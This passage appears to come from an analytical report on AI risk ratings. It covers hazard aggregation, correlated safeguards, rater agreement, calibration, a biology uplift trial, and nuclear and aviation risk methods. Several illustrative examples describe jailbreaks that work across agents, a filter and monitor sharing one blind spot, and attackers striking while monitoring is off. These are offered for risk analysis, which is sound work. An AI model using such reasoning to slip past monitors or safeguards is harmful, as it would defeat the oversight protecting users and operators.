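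Ratings can be wrong even within one hazard, because small harms can add up. Krisper compares a one-ounce leak that occurs five times an hour with a single ten-pound leak. Over a week, the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds, but a matrix from the US military standard MIL-STD-882C gives the ten-pound leak the higher rating. The retailer's matrix avoids this error because it measures severity by the total damage in a year.

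The number of hazards also depends on how analysts describe them. Suppose the critical hazard above is that an AI agent connected to 25 software tools leaks customer records. An analyst could list a leak through each tool as a separate scenario with a 0.008 chance per year. If at most one leak can happen in a year, the total chance of a leak is still 0.2. But each scenario now falls in likelihood class 2 and loss class 3, so the analyst would report 25 medium hazards instead of one critical hazard.

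| Method | One hazard | 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Highest band | Critical | Medium |
| Count | 1 critical | 25 medium |
| Average of the matrix scores | 7 | 5 |
| Sum of the matrix scores | 7 | 125 |
| Total expected loss per year | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Only the expected loss stays the same after the split. The retailer's policy lets any medium-risk agent run with a monthly review, so the retailer would allow an agent to run under the longer list that it might have stopped under the shorter one.

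This can happen without bad faith. A detailed list is useful because each tool may need a different safeguard, and careful analysts tend to list more scenarios than careless ones. An organisation can reduce the problem by setting the level of detail before anyone assigns ratings, and by rating the whole group of scenarios as well as each one.

### Shared causes and shared safeguards

Adding expected losses works even when hazards are linked, as long as one loss doesn't change the size of another. But the chance of a very bad year depends on how the hazards are linked. Keisler and Linkov's *Managing a Portfolio of Risks* lists simple addition among the simplified assumptions of traditional risk management, and correlated events among its current challenges.

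The twenty medium hazards show why correlation matters. Suppose each is a possible failure of a different AI agent. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more happen in the same year, causing a loss of at least $8 million, is about one in 10 million. Now suppose all twenty agents run on the same model and can fail only through a jailbreak that works on every one. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, but the chance of losing $16 million in a year is now one in 16.

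On the retailer's matrix, that single event is critical because it falls in likelihood class 3 and loss class 4. An assessor who looks at each agent separately will miss this hazard, even if all twenty medium ratings are correct.

Safeguards can also share a weakness. Suppose a filter and a monitor behind it each miss one harmful request in 100. If their errors are independent, one harmful request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the monitor misses half of the requests that the filter misses, perhaps because the same disguise works on both, one in 200 gets through. That is 50 times as many, even though each safeguard still misses only one in 100. Engineers can include such links in a fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine to cause an accident, but a list of bands cannot show them.

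Attackers create another kind of dependence by choosing when and where to strike. Cox (2008) warns in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that methods based on that formula, which were used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure from terrorism, may be a poor guide to spending. Suppose a system's monitoring is off half the time, and attacks succeed 20% of the time when it is off and never when it is on. The average vulnerability is 10%, so ten attacks a year at random times would produce one success on average. If the attackers strike only when monitoring is off, they can expect two.

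### Dividing a safety budget

Organisations often decide what to pay for by working down a ranking until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that this fails to get the most risk reduction for the money when the effects of different measures are uncertain and correlated. Overlap between safeguards causes a similar problem, even when the effect of each safeguard is known exactly.

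For example, a company expects to lose $100,000 a year to fraud and $50,000 a year to data leaks. It can afford two of three measures, which all cost the same:

| Measure | Effect on its own | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter A | Stops 80% of fraud losses | $80,000 |
| Fraud filter B | Stops 70% of fraud losses | $70,000 |
| Leak control | Stops 60% of leak losses | $30,000 |

Ranking the controls by individual savings selects the two fraud filters. If the filters miss cases independently, together they stop 94% of fraud losses (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) and save $94,000. If filter B catches only fraud that filter A would have caught anyway, the two together save $80,000. Filter A and the leak control save $110,000 in both cases.

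Bands could lead to the same mistake. If the fraud hazard is a 0.2 chance of losing $500,000 and the leak hazard is a 0.0625 chance of losing $800,000, fraud is rated high and leaks medium. A company that spends on high-rated hazards first would buy both filters.

Correlation matters even when safeguards don't overlap. Suppose two measures each have a 50% chance of saving $100,000, but they succeed or fail together because both depend on the same untested detection method. A third measure has an independent 50% chance of saving $90,000. The first two have a combined expected saving of $100,000, against $95,000 for one of them plus the third. But the first two have a 50% chance of saving nothing, compared with 25% for the mixed pair. A company that couldn't survive a year without any protection should choose the mixed pair.

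Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which means choosing the best combination of measures instead of the best individual ones. The practical objection is that this requires too much information. Ten possible measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, and few organisations could estimate the effect of each combination.

Ranking the remaining measures again after each choice takes less work. In the fraud example, once the company has filter A, only $20,000 of fraud losses remain, so filter B can't save more than that and the leak control becomes the better purchase. This method doesn't always find the best combination, but it avoids paying twice for the same protection. It requires estimates of what each measure would add, which the bands don't contain.

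### Accumulation across models and developers

The same arithmetic applies to a whole industry. Suppose each of ten AI developers has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. One developer might look acceptable when a regulator reviews it for one year. Over ten years, the ten developers have 100 developer-years of exposure, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This calculation assumes that the 1% stays constant, that one developer's catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another's, and that the number of developers stays the same. Different assumptions can change the answer a great deal:

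- If every developer halves its risk each year, the chance over the decade is about 18%.
- If all ten developers would fail together from one shared cause, it is about 10%, the same as for a single developer. Each catastrophe would then involve all ten and might be much worse.

The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from any developer. But even if every developer were rated correctly every year, the individual ratings would not show the 63%.

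Risk can build up in a similar way over repeated releases when developers judge each new model by its marginal risk over the previous one. If each release may be 5% riskier than the one before, the twentieth release after the original could be about 2.7 times as risky as the original. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline would prevent this drift. The risks of successive models also add together if the older models remain in use, and a model that anyone can download may stay in use for years. When a new model replaces an old one, its risk replaces the old model's risk instead of adding to it.

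*Risk Tiers*, a memo by Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) from an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies, while discussion tends to focus on individual companies. It calls for more standardised tiers, based on expected harm where possible, so that governments can see the total risk and each developer's share.

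The memo's example shows why tiers for individual systems aren't enough. It suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm from a system might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. Six independent systems with a 1% chance each would all pass, but the chance that at least one of them causes serious harm would be 5.9%, which is above the level that would rule out a single system.

A risk budget sets a limit on total risk and divides it among the sources. Caputo and colleagues mention such budgets as a way for risk managers to balance safety and cost across development and deployment. Their proposals for the whole industry are less specific. They call for ways to combine risk assessments and analyse each organisation's contribution. They want the limits to reflect society's tolerance for risk, but consider it an open question how to choose them, and suggest surveys of affected people as one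 starting point.

An industry-wide budget would probably be strict for each developer. To keep the chance of a catastrophe at 1% over a decade, each of ten independent developers would need to keep its annual risk to about one in 10,000, a hundredth of the 1% in the example. Equal shares would also bring back the splitting problem, since a company could double its allowance by dividing into two. Regulators could instead allocate shares by computing power or number of users, but neither measures risk directly.

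Any such division requires numbers, and Caputo and colleagues think some harms don't yet have usable ones. In their view, the severity of losing control of an AI system is hard to estimate, and damage to fundamental rights may be inherently qualitative. For such harms they recommend tiers based on scenarios, which a regulator couldn't add to a numerical budget.

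## Do assessors agree, and do the bands match what happens?

A total or budget built from risk ratings can be no more reliable than the ratings. Ratings can fail because assessors give the same case different bands (poor inter-rater reliability) or because the harm that follows doesn't match what the band implied (poor calibration). Agreement doesn't prove calibration, because assessors who share a mistaken rule will agree and still be wrong.

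### How readers interpret words for probability

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses seven fixed terms for likelihood and publishes a definition of each. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers take the terms as the IPCC means them. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

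One group saw no definitions, and a second could open the IPCC's definitions at any time. Two more saw a numerical range next to the term in every sentence, either the IPCC's own range or a narrower one. The table compares the first two groups by how many volunteers gave a range wholly within the IPCC's definition. It then compares median best estimates with and without numbers in the sentence.

| Term | IPCC definition | Range fits, no definitions | Range fits, table available | Median estimate, no numbers in sentence | Median estimate, numbers in sentence |
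|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 33% | 17% |

The test of fit was strict, because a volunteer failed if even one value fell outside the definition. But fewer than a quarter passed for any of these four terms, even though they could click to see the table. When the sentence gave no numbers, the median estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" were the same.

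Most wrong estimates were too close to 50%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers who make this error will underestimate dangers that experts call very likely and overestimate those they call very unlikely.

Putting the numbers in the sentence worked better than putting them in a separate table. It cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%, and the share of volunteers who put some terms in the wrong order from 64% to 50%. These gains are useful but leave a lot of confusion, some of which may come from the test itself. The researchers reworded four sentences to get enough examples of the low-probability terms, and three of these contained awkward double negatives.

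Later work suggests two improvements. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based numerical ranges on how people already use probability phrases, and found that these ranges communicated better than the IPCC's. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to give each term a default range and let authors narrow it when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65%–75%)".

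Like the volunteers who saw no definitions, readers of Anthropic's misalignment risk ratings aren't told what "very low" and "low" mean. Anthropic could easily add a numerical range in brackets, if it has one in mind.

### Labels that help people read a matrix

Readers of a risk matrix have to interpret two scales at once. Sutherland and colleagues tested how well members of the British public do this. In their first experiment, 1,426 people saw flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high end of each axis, or a short text. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two measures had reduced the likelihood more.

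Average scores ranged from 7.2 to 7.8 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells produced significantly higher scores than the text, by about half a question.

A second experiment, with 1,273 people, varied the numbers on the axes. The researchers told every participant that each level stood for a value five times as large as the one before. Participants who saw the levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 7.6 correct answers, while those who saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 averaged 10.4. The larger labels made it easier to answer questions about how many times likelier one risk was than another, but most of the advantage remained when the researchers excluded those questions.

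The retailer could apply this result by relabelling the four classes on each axis of its matrix 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and multiplying the labels instead of adding them. The refund hazard would then score 1,000 (100 times 10), and the daily limit on refunds would reduce that to 100. On the original matrix, the sum drops only from 5 to 4 and the band stays medium. The tenfold drop somewhat overstates the improvement, since expected loss falls by a factor of 6.7, but it does show that the improvement is large.

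Better labels don't make a matrix easy to use. With an average score of 10.4, people still got more than 40% of the comparisons wrong. The participants were mostly new to risk matrices and spent less than half an hour on the whole survey, so professionals might do better.

### Disagreement over software vulnerabilities

Assessors may disagree about which rating to assign. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws, was designed to prevent such disagreement. An assessor chooses values for eight metrics, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something, and a formula turns them into a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10 critical.

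In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to each rate four of eight flaws. Participants disagreed most about "scope", which records whether a flaw affects parts of a system beyond the component that contains it. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers compared scope ratings, about 60% of participants chose one answer and 40% the other, and the agreement coefficient, which is 1 when everyone agrees, was below 0.1.

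Participants also disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code on a web page and the code runs when someone visits. The official guidance counts visiting the page as an action by the victim, but only 58% of participants rated it that way.

One such choice can change the band. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw of this kind scores 6.1 (medium) if the assessor treats the visit as an action and 7.2 (high) if not, assuming the flaw requires no special access, affects other components, and slightly harms the confidentiality and integrity of data.

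Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same flaws again. The severity band changed in 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%), and 68% of these participants changed at least one rating. Of the 51 changes, 27 were to a higher band and 24 to a lower one, which looks more like random variation than a shared change of opinion. Assessors whose own ratings vary this much won't reliably agree with each other.

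Individuals seem to be more consistent with probability words. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several earlier reviews found that each person interprets such words consistently, though some studies dispute this, and that interpretations differ a lot from person to person.

The CVSS results probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues picked metrics and flaws that experts had called troublesome, and participants rated them alone, although colleagues always or often review the scores of 55% of the participants at work. But an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, used mostly randomly chosen flaws and an older version of CVSS. Its 384 participants gave a different severity from the US National Vulnerability Database in 38% of their ratings.

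Wunder's more experienced participants weren't more accurate, although another study had found that experience helps. Participants who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% had never opened them. Consulting written definitions therefore seems to help assessors, as it helps readers of climate reports.

A questionnaire and a formula don't guarantee that people assessing an AI system will agree. For example, two officials who fill in Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the same system could disagree about how reversible a decision is.

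### Middle categories and agreement by chance

People who rate things on a scale often avoid its ends. The pull towards 50% among readers of the IPCC's sentences is one example. Many medium ratings don't prove that assessors avoided the ends, though. Wunder and colleagues cite an analysis by Gallon of about 40,000 flaws published between 1999 and 2009, most of which had medium CVSS scores. The flaws may have been of moderate severity, or the formula may have turned a wide range of answers into medium scores.

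Assessors can also work backwards from the band they want. One of Wunder's participants reported picking an arbitrary value for a metric to force a low score. The completed form then appears to explain a rating that the assessor had already chosen. An organisation could check whether assessors avoid the extreme bands by slipping in test cases whose severity experts have already established and counting how often assessors move them towards the middle.

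Overuse of one band also makes agreement look better than it is. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two assessors each rate 90% of systems medium and 10% high. If they assigned the ratings at random in those proportions, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agreed on 85% of systems, kappa would be only 0.17.

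### Agreement under the EU AI Act

Much less evidence exists for AI. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), a study of AI in mobile and wearable devices, comes closest to measuring agreement on the Act's bands. A language model sorted 138 possible uses into unacceptable, high and low risk, and two of the researchers also classified them by hand. They agreed with the model on 85% of the uses.

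The study put 58% of the uses in the high band and 41% in the low one. If the model and the researchers both used the bands in roughly those proportions, chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.7, which is respectable. But the uses were short, model-generated descriptions, and a real product usually has several functions and an unclear purpose. The 85% figure also measures agreement between people and a model, so it doesn't show how often two companies' lawyers would agree.

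*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.69, but its four raters were sorting 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three types. They agreed most about documentation requirements and least about which requirements concern risks specific to AI, which took more expert judgement. Classifying a system takes at least as much judgement, because the assessor has to interpret both the law and the product.

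Even a careful assessor often can't classify a system. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a German study of 106 AI systems in companies, classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and found the remaining 40% unclear. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. These systems later became the first batch in appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which holds 641.

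The 40% figure describes uncertainty about the rules and the systems, not how often assessors disagree. The appliedAI Institute says some classifications were unclear because it had too little information about the system. The figure is also out of date, because the study appeared before the Act was final and didn't consider the exceptions in Article 6(3).

A newer study, appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business Safe Bets*, couldn't conclusively classify 69 of 628 start-ups, or 11%. It rated 142 of the others high-risk, so the high-risk share of the whole sample is between 23% and 34%. This range is much narrower than the one in 2023, although start-ups may be easier to classify than large companies' systems.

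*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) studied 78 employees of a large company who classified AI systems with an online tool. The tool asked questions based on the Act and offered definitions, examples and links to the relevant articles. In the first phase, researchers watched 11 employees apply it to their own projects. Another 67 then used it unobserved. The employees had trouble with the Act's definitions and scope, and clear explanations and practical examples helped them. Because each of the first 11 employees classified a different project, that phase couldn't show whether two people would give the same project the same band.

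Schnitzer and colleagues also point out that a system can be both high-risk and subject to the transparency duties of the limited-risk band. If one assessor answers "high" and another "limited", both may be right about part of the system, but a study that allows only one answer per system would count their answers as disagreement.

In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), they include general principles and examples from various sectors. The examples should help assessors classify similar systems. To measure how much the guidelines help, the Commission could give the same 50 real product files to two groups of independent assessors, one with the guidelines and one without, and publish the level of agreement within each group. The same design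 could test severity ratings for AI incidents.

### How to test a band's calibration

A risk band can be tested against what happens only if it stands for a range of probabilities that a specific event will happen within a specific period. Assessors must assign the band before the outcome is known, and someone must then record the outcome of every rated case, including those in which the event did not happen.

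Likelihood class 3 in the retailer's matrix meets these conditions, because it covers hazards with a chance of 0.01 to 0.1 per year. If a group of companies pooled 300 such hazards, they should see between 3 and 30 events in a year, allowing for random variation. Sixty events would show that the assessors had rated many hazards too low.

Small samples show much less. If 20 hazards each have a 5% chance of happening, the probability that none does is 36%, so a company that sees none happen can't tell whether its assessors were accurate or too pessimistic. Linked hazards are even less informative, because 300 agents that run on one model may all fail together or not at all.

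A good rating has to be calibrated, but it also has to separate the hazards that cause harm from those that don't. If 5% of all hazards cause harm each year, an assessor who gives every hazard a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings don't help anyone choose between the hazards.

When a band such as "critical" has no stated probability, researchers can't check whether the observed harm rate matches it. They can only test whether harm is more common in higher bands, for example in critical cases than in high ones.

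### Severity scores and exploitation

CVSS scores are precise, but they don't make testable predictions. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, stresses that it measures the severity of a flaw and that people shouldn't use it to measure risk. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 56% of respondents still used CVSS in their risk assessments, and 59% used it to decide which flaws to deal with first.

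A score of 9.8 therefore does not measure how likely an attack is. Wunder and colleagues also cite Spring and colleagues, who object that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

FIRST also publishes the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Researchers can test these estimates against what happens. If the estimates are accurate, attackers will exploit about 50 of every 1,000 flaws with an EPSS probability of 5%. If they exploit 200, the estimates are too low.

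A security team can compare CVSS and EPSS by their results. In an invented example, attackers exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws. One team fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7.0, and another fixes every flaw above a chosen EPSS probability.

| | CVSS rule | EPSS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 5,000 | 800 |
| Of these, flaws that attackers exploit | 400 | 350 |
| Share of exploited flaws that the team fixed | 80% | 70% |
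| Share of fixes that were needed | 8% | 44% |

The first team prevents more attacks but does over six times as much work. Which rule is better depends on how much an attack costs relative to a fix. If an attack costs a hundred times as much, the 50 extra attacks the first team prevents would cost as much as 5,000 fixes, which is more than the 4,200 extra fixes it makes. If an attack costs only fifty times as much, the second team's rule is better.

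EPSS estimates only the likelihood part of expected loss, so a team still needs to estimate severity. It gives the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw anywhere, so a company has to judge its own exposure. Researchers can check the predictions only against detected attacks.

Like weather warnings, ratings of software flaws suit this kind of testing, because analysts rate thousands of flaws and learn within weeks which ones attackers use.

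### A "High" rating and a laboratory trial

In July 2025, OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a precautionary High rating in biology. A randomised trial that summer came unusually close to testing the ability that such a rating describes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

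The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to the models did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The success rate with access was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with access cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

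So few people succeeded that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

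The trial neither confirms nor refutes the precautionary High rating. It found no clear advantage on the main measure, but the interval reaches 2.62, which doesn't rule out the ability.

Even a more precise trial wouldn't have settled the question, because OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify how much help a novice must get. If High meant at least tripling a novice's chance of success, this trial would be evidence against the rating for the models it tested. If High meant raising that chance by a fifth, the pooled estimate of 1.4 would weakly support the rating.

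The trial also differed from the situation that the threshold describes:

- The list of models doesn't include ChatGPT agent, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks.
- The laboratory and materials were provided, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, which made the work easier than a real attempt would be.
- Participants worked four hours a day and couldn't study the tasks at home, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. A determined attacker might get more out of the same models.

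Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The results are more informative about the tests that developers use. The researchers chose models that did well on written biology tests, including one on virology troubleshooting, but these scores didn't translate into a large advantage in the laboratory. The trial can't show how much a newer model such as Astra would help a novice.

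### Rare catastrophes and intermediate predictions

Outcomes are nearly useless for testing ratings of the worst harms. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year and another puts it at 1 in 100. The first estimate implies a 99.9% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 90.4% chance. Ten such years would favour the first estimate slightly, but not enough to justify changing a policy. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to reject a constant annual risk of 1% at the usual 5% significance level.

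Pooling data from ten developers would shorten this to 30 years if their risks were independent and equal. By then, the models would have changed so often that the result would be weak evidence about the current ones.

Safeguards also make it hard to check ratings against outcomes. If a High rating leads a developer to add strong protections and no attack follows, the protections may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. To tell which from outcomes, someone would have to release the same model without protections, which would defeat the purpose of the rating. A controlled trial can safely remove a safeguard because the tasks are harmless.

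Developers can instead test the steps that lead to a catastrophe. For misuse in biology, a simple version is:

Successful attacks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share that then succeed

A developer could attach a prediction about each factor to its rating. The numbers in this hypothetical example are only illustrative.

| Factor | Prediction | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The developer finds fewer than 20 serious attempts a month to get help with a biological weapon | Account records and reports from the authorities |
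| Getting past the safeguards | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 prohibited requests receive a useful answer | Outside testers and samples of real requests |
| Success with the model's help | The model at most doubles the share of novices who complete a harmless workflow | A randomised laboratory trial |

In a survey related to Hong's trial, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, or about 9 and 21 people. Five people in the internet group succeeded, and chance could explain that shortfall. Only four succeeded in the group with models, which is too far below the prediction for chance to be a likely explanation. The respondents clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with a model's help. Their predictions also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25,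 which the trial can't rule out because its interval reaches 2.62.

Tests of the separate factors have limits too. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. Attackers adapt, so a filter that stops 999 in 1,000 requests this month may stop fewer once they learn to disguise their requests. Success on a harmless workflow may also be a poor guide to success with a weapon, and no acceptable experiment can check whether it is.

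Even so, outsiders can find errors early if a developer publishes such predictions. If testers get useful answers to 1 in 50 prohibited requests instead of the predicted 1 in 1,000, the estimate of residual risk is wrong by a factor of 20 at that step, and the developer can correct it before anyone is harmed.

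## How do nuclear power, aviation and functional safety use levels?

Nuclear power and aviation, like AI, have few disasters to learn from, so engineers have long estimated the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps. They also sort hazards and equipment into levels, many of which have numerical limits, unlike most AI bands. Complex software is the exception. Its levels describe how carefully a company must develop it, because engineers couldn't show by testing that its failure rate was low enough.

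### Nuclear power: event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which models the chains of events that could lead to an accident. An event tree starts with a disturbance and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and traces the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Suppose a reactor loses its outside electricity supply on average once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start. If neither does, a steam-driven pump with battery-powered controls can cool the core for a few hours while operators try to restore power.

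The fault tree for the generators has two branches:

- Each generator fails to start on 2% of attempts. If these failures are independent, both generators fail on 0.04% of attempts (0.02 × 0.02).
- A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, disables both on 0.1% of attempts.

Either branch alone would leave the reactor without generator power, so the analyst adds their probabilities to get about 0.0014. The analyst then uses that result in the event tree, along with a 5% chance that the pump fails and a 10% chance that operators don't restore power in time.

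| Generators | Pump | Power restored in time | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.05 × 0.9986 = 0.0499 | Safe |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.00006 | Safe |
| Both fail | Works | No | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0000067 | Core damage |
| Both fail | Fails | Too late to matter | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.05 = 0.0000035 | Core damage |

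The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency of about one in 100,000 per year. A full assessment adds up many more sequences, from many kinds of disturbance.

The trees also help the owner choose between improvements. A third generator of the same kind would make it very unlikely that all of them fail independently, but it would not reduce the risk from bad fuel, so the chance of losing all the generators would drop only from 0.0014 to about 0.0010. Better fuel checks that halved the risk from bad fuel would lower it to 0.0009.

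### What the core damage figure is for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark for core damage. This benchmark is legally weaker than a requirement, although Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe it as something operators must demonstrate. The commission's safety goal policy set goals for health but no numerical goal for core damage (NRC, 1997). For example, the risk of fatal cancer from a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the nearby population's cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC (1998) called core damage frequency a "subsidiary objective" to these health goals, and the NRC (2000) records that its advisers had wanted to make it a fundamental goal, at one in 10,000.

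According to an NRC document on the goals, the results of risk assessments were still too uncertain for the commission to use numerical objectives as licensing requirements. The NRC also relies on defence in depth, which another NRC document describes as successive measures, including safety margins, that prevent or limit damage when something goes wrong.

The numbers matter more when an owner wants to change a plant. Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats an increase in core damage frequency of less than one in a million per reactor-year as very small. An increase of up to one in 100,000 can be acceptable if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000, and the NRC doesn't normally consider larger increases. These are also risk bands, but an engineer can calculate which one a change falls into.

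### The Reactor Safety Study and Fukushima

The first full assessment of this kind was the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In 1978 a review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

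Two months later, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Although the study's total was unreliable, its trees had identified small coolant leaks, the kind of accident that happened there, as a major source of risk.

The 2011 Fukushima accident showed how much a risk assessment can miss. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. If the invented reactor had a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a flood that disabled every source of power, that flood would add ten times as much risk as all the sequences in the table combined. An analyst who left it out would understate the total by a factor of 11, even if they had measured the generators' reliability carefully.

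Critics can also compare the estimates with the historical record. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the NRC's benchmark rate.

Defenders of the method reply that the three meltdowns at Fukushima had one cause, and that Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the rate is about one in 4,800. With only three accidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 23,000 to one in 1,700, which includes the benchmark. The record is therefore weak evidence against the benchmark, but it doesn't support claims that core damage is far rarer. Defenders can also rightly say that leaving out a flood is the analyst's mistake, and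 that a qualitative assessment could make it too, but a precise total can make the omission harder to notice.

### Aviation: from severity to a probability

Aircraft makers classify each failure condition by its worst effects, and the class determines how rare the condition has to be. The table uses *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

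| Class | Typical effect | Required rarity | Upper limit per flight hour, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
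| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

A "catastrophic" label therefore sets a target that the manufacturer has to show the design meets. It doesn't mean that the aircraft is dangerous. OpenAI's "Critical" label comes with no such target.

The limit of one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The FAA explains that regulators started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, so the limit for each is one in a billion. That limit depends on two rough estimates and a convenient assumption about the number of failure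 conditions.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that even a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If each aircraft had 100 potential catastrophic failures, all exactly at this one-in-a-billion limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophic failures over the same period. The FAA says its figures aren't accident-rate goals, and that service experience shows the safety achieved with them remains acceptable.

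The FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on calculated probabilities alone. A single failure must not be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough to show compliance. The FAA also considers it currently infeasible to calculate the probability of errors by crews and maintenance staff, so manufacturers have to show that people can recognise a problem and respond in time.

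### Functional safety: integrity levels

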